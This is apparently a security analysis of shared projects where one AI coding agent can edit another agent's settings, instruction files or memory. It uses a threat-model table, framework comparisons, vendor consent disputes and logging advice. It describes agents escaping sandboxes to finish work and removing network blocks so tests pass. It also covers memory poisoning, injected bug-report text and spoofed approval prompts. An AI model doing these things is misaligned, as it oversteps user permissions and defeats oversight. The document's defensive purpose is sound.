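| Principal: authors of outside text | Which agents read text from strangers, and what can those agents change? | No write access to control files for those agents | Developer |
| Principal: other programs | Which programs run or load what an agent wrote, and with what authority? | The same box as the agents, or use only after a reviewed merge | Developer |
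| Asset: control files | Who may change each file? | Approval tied to the file's content | Maker of the agent that loads the file |
| Asset: credentials | Does any agent need to hold the key itself? | Keys outside the workspace, each limited to one service | Developer |
| Asset: saved memory | Where did each note come from, and how long should it last? | Separate memory for each agent, with sources and expiry dates | Maker of the agent that loads the memory |
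| Asset: the merge point | Who checks changes to control files? | A separate list of those changes in every review | Project team |
| Channel: shared files | Does more than one agent need to write this file? | Read-only access for the others | Developer |
| Channel: messages between agents | Does the receiving agent trust a peer's report more than a web page? | The same checks for both | Maker of the receiving agent |
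| Channel: local services | Can the service tell which agent is connecting? | A separate identity for each agent | Maker of the service |
| Loading time: start of a session | Has a control file changed since someone approved it? | Comparison with the approved version | Maker of the agent that loads the file |
| Loading time: during a session | Can a change take effect before anyone sees it? | A fixed copy of the control files for the whole session | Maker of the agent that loads the file |
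| Loading time: unattended runs | What happens if a file has changed and nobody can answer a prompt? | Reviewed versions only, otherwise the run stops | Project team |
| Trusted components | Can any agent change the sandbox rules, the merge tool or the activity log? | Storage that no agent can write to | Developer |
| Out of scope | Who has accepted each remaining risk? | A written list, revised whenever the set of agents changes | Developer |

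The loading times need their own rows because they determine how much time people have to catch a bad change. If B loads its instructions only at the start of a session, a change that A makes this afternoon may do nothing until tomorrow morning. C starts after each change to the project, so an edit to its settings could take effect within minutes, with nobody watching. For most developers with a setup like this, C is probably the right place to start because it runs unattended.

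The example's threat model can reasonably exclude some threats, such as an unknown flaw in the operating system's kernel or an intruder who already has administrator rights. It should include an agent that edits a peer's control file. Each maker's threat model may look complete for its own product and still leave out that edit, A's because the file belongs to another product and B's because the user trusted the folder.

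### Harm without an attacker

In its May 2026 engineering post, Anthropic divides the risks from agents into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. Any of these can lead A to loosen C's settings. Suppose those settings block a test that needs the network, and the developer has asked A to get every test to pass. The developer could tell A to remove the block. A could also remove it without being told, because that is the quickest way to finish the job. Or an attacker could use text in a bug report to get A to remove it.

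An overeager agent goes further than its user wanted in order to complete a task. Anthropic has seen its own models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish their work. It expects more capable models to make fewer obvious errors but to be better at finding ways around restrictions, including ones that nobody thought to write down. In a shared project, another agent's settings are an obvious candidate for such a workaround.

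In a March response to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Anthropic (2026) describes an agent that has no access to email but passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation. The user had granted access to the calendar and nothing malfunctioned, but the user never meant to allow the message. According to Anthropic, NIST's guidance covers outside attackers and people who misuse a system on purpose, and defines a security incident as something done "without lawful authority". A's edit to C's settings might not meet that definition, because the user's account allows it.

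NIST was already aware of part of this problem. Its January request, *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, which Anthropic was answering, lists models that harm security without hostile input as a risk.

A threat model should also include plain mistakes. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and emails from a particular person. The agent could read this as two separate groups or as only the emails that fit both descriptions. A request to "clean up the old agent settings" is just as ambiguous. If A deletes a file that B still uses, it may remove rules that limited what B could do.

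The cause affects which defences help. A scanner that looks for hostile instructions won't find any if A acted on its own initiative, but a limit on what A can write works whatever the cause. Deny-lists are more useful against accidents than against attackers, because a careless agent isn't searching for the one file missing from the list. An overeager agent falls in between, since it may try several routes until one works.

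### Memory and trust between agents

Anthropic's engineering post warns about two problems that could grow as agents retain more information and work together more. The first is persistent memory poisoning, in which harmful text gets into something the agent reloads at every start, such as saved notes or an instruction file. Anthropic's response to NIST explains that this is hard to catch because the agent checked the text when it first arrived, perhaps weeks earlier, and its later actions look like normal reasoning from information it already trusts.

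An agent can also mislead itself by saving a wrong conclusion and treating it as settled. In a shared project, the error can spread. If A wrongly concludes that a security test is obsolete and writes that in an instruction file that all three agents load, B and C will start from the same mistake.

The second warning is about trust between agents. A main agent can have a subagent read risky material and return only structured facts, which keeps the original text away from the main agent. But if the main agent trusts the subagent's report more than it would trust a web page, hostile content gains credibility by passing through the subagent. Anthropic told NIST that shared file systems can also spread such content, and that there is no established way to verify the integrity of what passes through them.

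Agents from different makers may be more exposed to this than a main agent and its subagent, because a line that agent A adds to agent B's instruction file isn't labelled as second-hand. A maker that builds both a main agent and its subagent can at least label the subagent's report that way.

Anthropic says the threats it described to NIST come from its research and internal testing, not from observed incidents. By contrast, OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, says similar risks are not theoretical and cites an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini. Neither source shows how often agents from different makers affect each other in this way.

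### What the published frameworks cover

OWASP's list for agentic applications has ten entries. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* and Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* define them briefly. None of these definitions mentions one agent changing another's settings, though several entries cover part of the problem.

MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques, comes closer to covering shared environments. MITRE worked with the security company Zenity to add 14 techniques and sub-techniques for agents. According to *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, a malicious change to a configuration file can outlast a single agent and affect every agent that shares the configuration. *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, which covers memory and conversation history, instead describes an attack on one target agent.

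The closest match is the *Cross-Agent / Inter-Agent Abuse* entry in a framework from the security company Pillar Security. It includes the case where one agent writes files that another runs with higher privileges. The entry recommends separate workspaces and limits on handoffs, and is linked to OWASP's categories for privilege abuse and communication between agents.

| Entry | Does it reach a peer's control files? |
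|---|---|
| OWASP, identity and privilege abuse | Partly. It covers misuse of inherited access, which may be the result of the edit. |
| OWASP, agentic supply chain | Partly. It includes compromised agents and prompts that alter behaviour. |
| OWASP, memory and context poisoning | Yes for saved memory, and arguably for instruction files. Settings and hooks fit less well. |
| OWASP, insecure communication between agents | Only if a control file counts as a message. |
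| OWASP, cascading failures | It covers a fault that spreads across agents, whatever started it. |
| OWASP, rogue agents | It covers the agent that makes the edit, including one that drifts without an attacker. |
| MITRE, modified configuration | Yes, but only when an adversary is behind the change. |
| MITRE, context poisoning | Only from the side of the one agent that receives the text. |
| Pillar Security, cross-agent abuse | Yes, when the second agent runs the file with more authority. |

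A team that uses only one of these frameworks could easily miss the problem or file it under an entry that leads to the wrong defence. For instance, encrypting messages between agents wouldn't stop A from editing a file that B loads. MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, D3FEND, also doesn't yet link either MITRE technique to the files or programs it affects, so defenders can't use those links to find countermeasures.

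NIST's work on agents is less advanced. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes a plan to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI. (The project's name referred to "Securing AI Systems" until October 2026, when NIST changed it to comply with an executive order.) The plan has separate parts for single agents and for several agents, but both were still proposals in October. The part on several agents would be the natural place to cover peers' control files, if NIST includes tools that were not designed to work together.

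*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents to NIST's January request widely agreed that basic security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, said in its own response, *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), that guidance on how several agents should interact securely has significant gaps.

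### Does trusting a folder cover later changes?

The makers of several agents treat a user's decision to trust a folder as consent to the configuration inside it. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* reports that Anthropic, responding in 2026 to a report from the security company Adversa AI, said that accepting the trust prompt counts as consent to everything the project contains, including its lists of tool servers. Adversa AI argued that the prompt doesn't tell developers enough about what they are accepting, and that an earlier version had included a clearer warning. It didn't object to the trust boundary itself.

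The question for a shared environment is whether that consent extends to files that change afterwards. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes reports that the security company sent to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in February 2026. All three closed them as something other than a security bug. By Mindgard's account, they gave these reasons:

- Anthropic said that trusting a workspace means trusting the repository's contents as they develop, and that users should rely on code review to catch bad changes.
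- OpenAI said that the user had already trusted the repository, and that asking again after each change could cause approval fatigue. It added that users might get overlapping prompts if several tools all did this.
- Google said that the behaviour was intended.

The makers' public documentation is consistent with this. Anthropic's November 2026 documentation says that Claude Code records which directories a user has trusted, although a project's tool servers have their own approval prompt. Google's *Trusted Folders* explains that Gemini CLI lists the commands, tool servers, hooks and other settings it has found before the user decides whether to trust a folder. Trusting the folder unlocks the program's full functionality there.

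Mindgard replies that people who approve a folder can judge only what it contains that day, not what someone who joins the project in six months will add. It also doubts that reviewers will notice a small configuration change among dozens of edited files. It proposes storing a hash of each relevant file when the user approves the folder, then showing the differences and asking again if a hash no longer matches. Mindgard expects such prompts to be rare because tool lists and hooks seldom change once a project is running. It notes that Cursor fixed a similar flaw within 13 days in 2025.

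The makers' position has some merit. A trust decision is useless unless it lasts for some time, and code review is a real safeguard when the change comes from a colleague.

But code review doesn't protect one agent from another on the same machine. A's edit is in the live folder as soon as A saves the file, and B can load it before anyone records the change or sends it for review. Mindgard wrote about changes from other people, but its argument is stronger for a peer agent because code review, the safeguard Anthropic relies on, comes too late.

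A reasonable compromise is to ask the user again when hooks, tool servers or permission settings change, and to rely on existing trust in the folder for everything else. The hook checks in Codex and Gemini CLI already do part of this.

A second dispute concerns the approval prompt. Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes a case where the prompt named a harmless-looking file, but the edit would have changed a sensitive one instead. Anthropic first answered that this "falls outside our current threat model", because the user had trusted the directory and approved the edit. Wiz called such consent "formally present but substantively empty". Amazon, Cursor and Google treated the reported behavior as a vulnerability and fixed it.

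Anthropic later told Wiz that it had added a warning for such edits nine days before the report arrived, as part of its own security work. It had improved the prompt even though it didn't accept that the old one was a vulnerability. A tool's maker may reduce a risk that it doesn't consider its responsibility, but a developer writing a threat model shouldn't count on that.

The team behind the bug-report assistant made a broader version of the consent argument to Eykholt and colleagues, telling them that users who tag a report for the agent "are consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". The researchers answered that users can't consent to instructions they can't see, since a report can contain text visible to the agent but not to a person reading the page.

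### Recording who changed what

If nobody can prevent every change to a control file, the developer at least needs to know when one happens and which agent made it. A useful record would include the file, the time, the agent and session, the old and new content, and whether a person approved the edit. The agents must not be able to write to the record, or one could hide or alter its own entries.

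When agents share one account, file ownership doesn't show which agent made a change, and a monitor can miss work that an agent passes to a background service. Giving each agent its own copy of the project solves most of the problem, because each merge then comes from one known agent. NIST has published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for AI agents, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A standard identity for each agent would help only if the programs that write and load files used it.

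Existing security logs may not be enough to detect or explain an attack. In the systems that Eykholt and colleagues tested, monitoring tools didn't flag the agent's activity because it came from trusted internal services. The products also didn't always log the steps that led an agent to an action, which makes it harder to tell an attack from a mistake afterwards. Anthropic points out that when a harmful tool result steers an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

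Alerts can draw attention to the few changes that matter. Wiz sells a monitor that reports writes to sensitive files and can raise an alert's severity if the write came from an AI coding assistant. A more specific rule would help when agents share a project. An alert could have high priority when one agent writes a control file that only another agent loads, and higher priority still if the first agent has read text from outside the project in the same session. Edits to an instruction file that the agents share could have lower priority because they are often routine.

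An alert can prevent harm only if someone, or some program, acts on it in time:

time of the change < time of the response < time of the next load.

Suppose A changes C's settings at 10:00 and the build system starts C at 10:01. A developer who reads the alert at 10:30 is too late to stop the run and can only clean up. For unattended agents, the program that starts the session should compare the files with their approved versions and stop if they differ. Anthropic similarly expects that classifier checks at the start of each session will need to become more common.

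Deciding whether a changed file is harmful is a separate problem. In *Beyond source code*, Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra (2026) sort the files that agents rely on into those that execute code, instruct the agent, connect it to services or extend it. They report that ordinary malware scanners often miss harmful instruction files because the files are valid text. One that told an agent to steal credentials went undetected for almost two months. Both work for Google, which sells an AI-based scanner for such files. Their other advice, which doesn't depend on that product, is to have a written policy on which agent-facing files a repository may contain and to review those files automatically before each merge.

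### Who is responsible?

In the threat model above, the developer owns seven of the 16 rows, the agents' makers own six, the project team owns two, and the maker of the local service owns one. A developer who works alone is also the project team and therefore owns nine rows, probably without any security training.

Each party's responsibilities follow from what it knows and controls. An agent's maker is best placed to check the files the agent loads, but doesn't know which other agents are on the machine. The developer does know, and decides whether they share a folder. The project team controls what reaches the main copy. None can do another's part well, but if a maker does nothing, the developer can compensate by isolating that maker's agent.

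Problems that involve two products may still have no owner. If A reads a hostile web page that a user saved in the project and then changes B's settings, A's maker can answer that no model resists every attack, and B's maker can answer that the user trusted the folder. Both answers would fit positions that makers have already taken, and both companies might refuse to accept a researcher's report as a bug. OpenAI's worry about overlapping prompts is a smaller example of this problem, since each maker can design its own prompts but nobody designs the combined experience.

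Cloud computing has a partial answer in the shared responsibility model, in which the provider and the customer each have a published list of duties. Eykholt and colleagues write that developers of AI agents, by contrast, often leave security to the model or to users who can't fully assess the risks. They want researchers to supply ready-made protections, such as a hardened sandbox that a developer can add with a simple call. That would suit the rows that the developer owns, because it requires less expertise. This matters because customers may misuse the controls they already have. Adversa AI's chief technology officer told Help Net Security that the company hadn't often seen customers use Claude Code's managed settings securely.

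Anthropic argues against prescribing how agents should interact for now, because makers are still trying many designs and early rules could lock in the wrong one. It prefers shared measurements, open standards and testing across companies. As a maker, Anthropic has an interest in avoiding mandates, but its concern is reasonable for detailed technical rules. The concern applies much less to disclosure, because makers could publish which control files each release loads, when it loads them and whether it checks them for changes, without altering how their agents work. A developer could then fill in the rows on control files and loading times from documentation instead of guessing.
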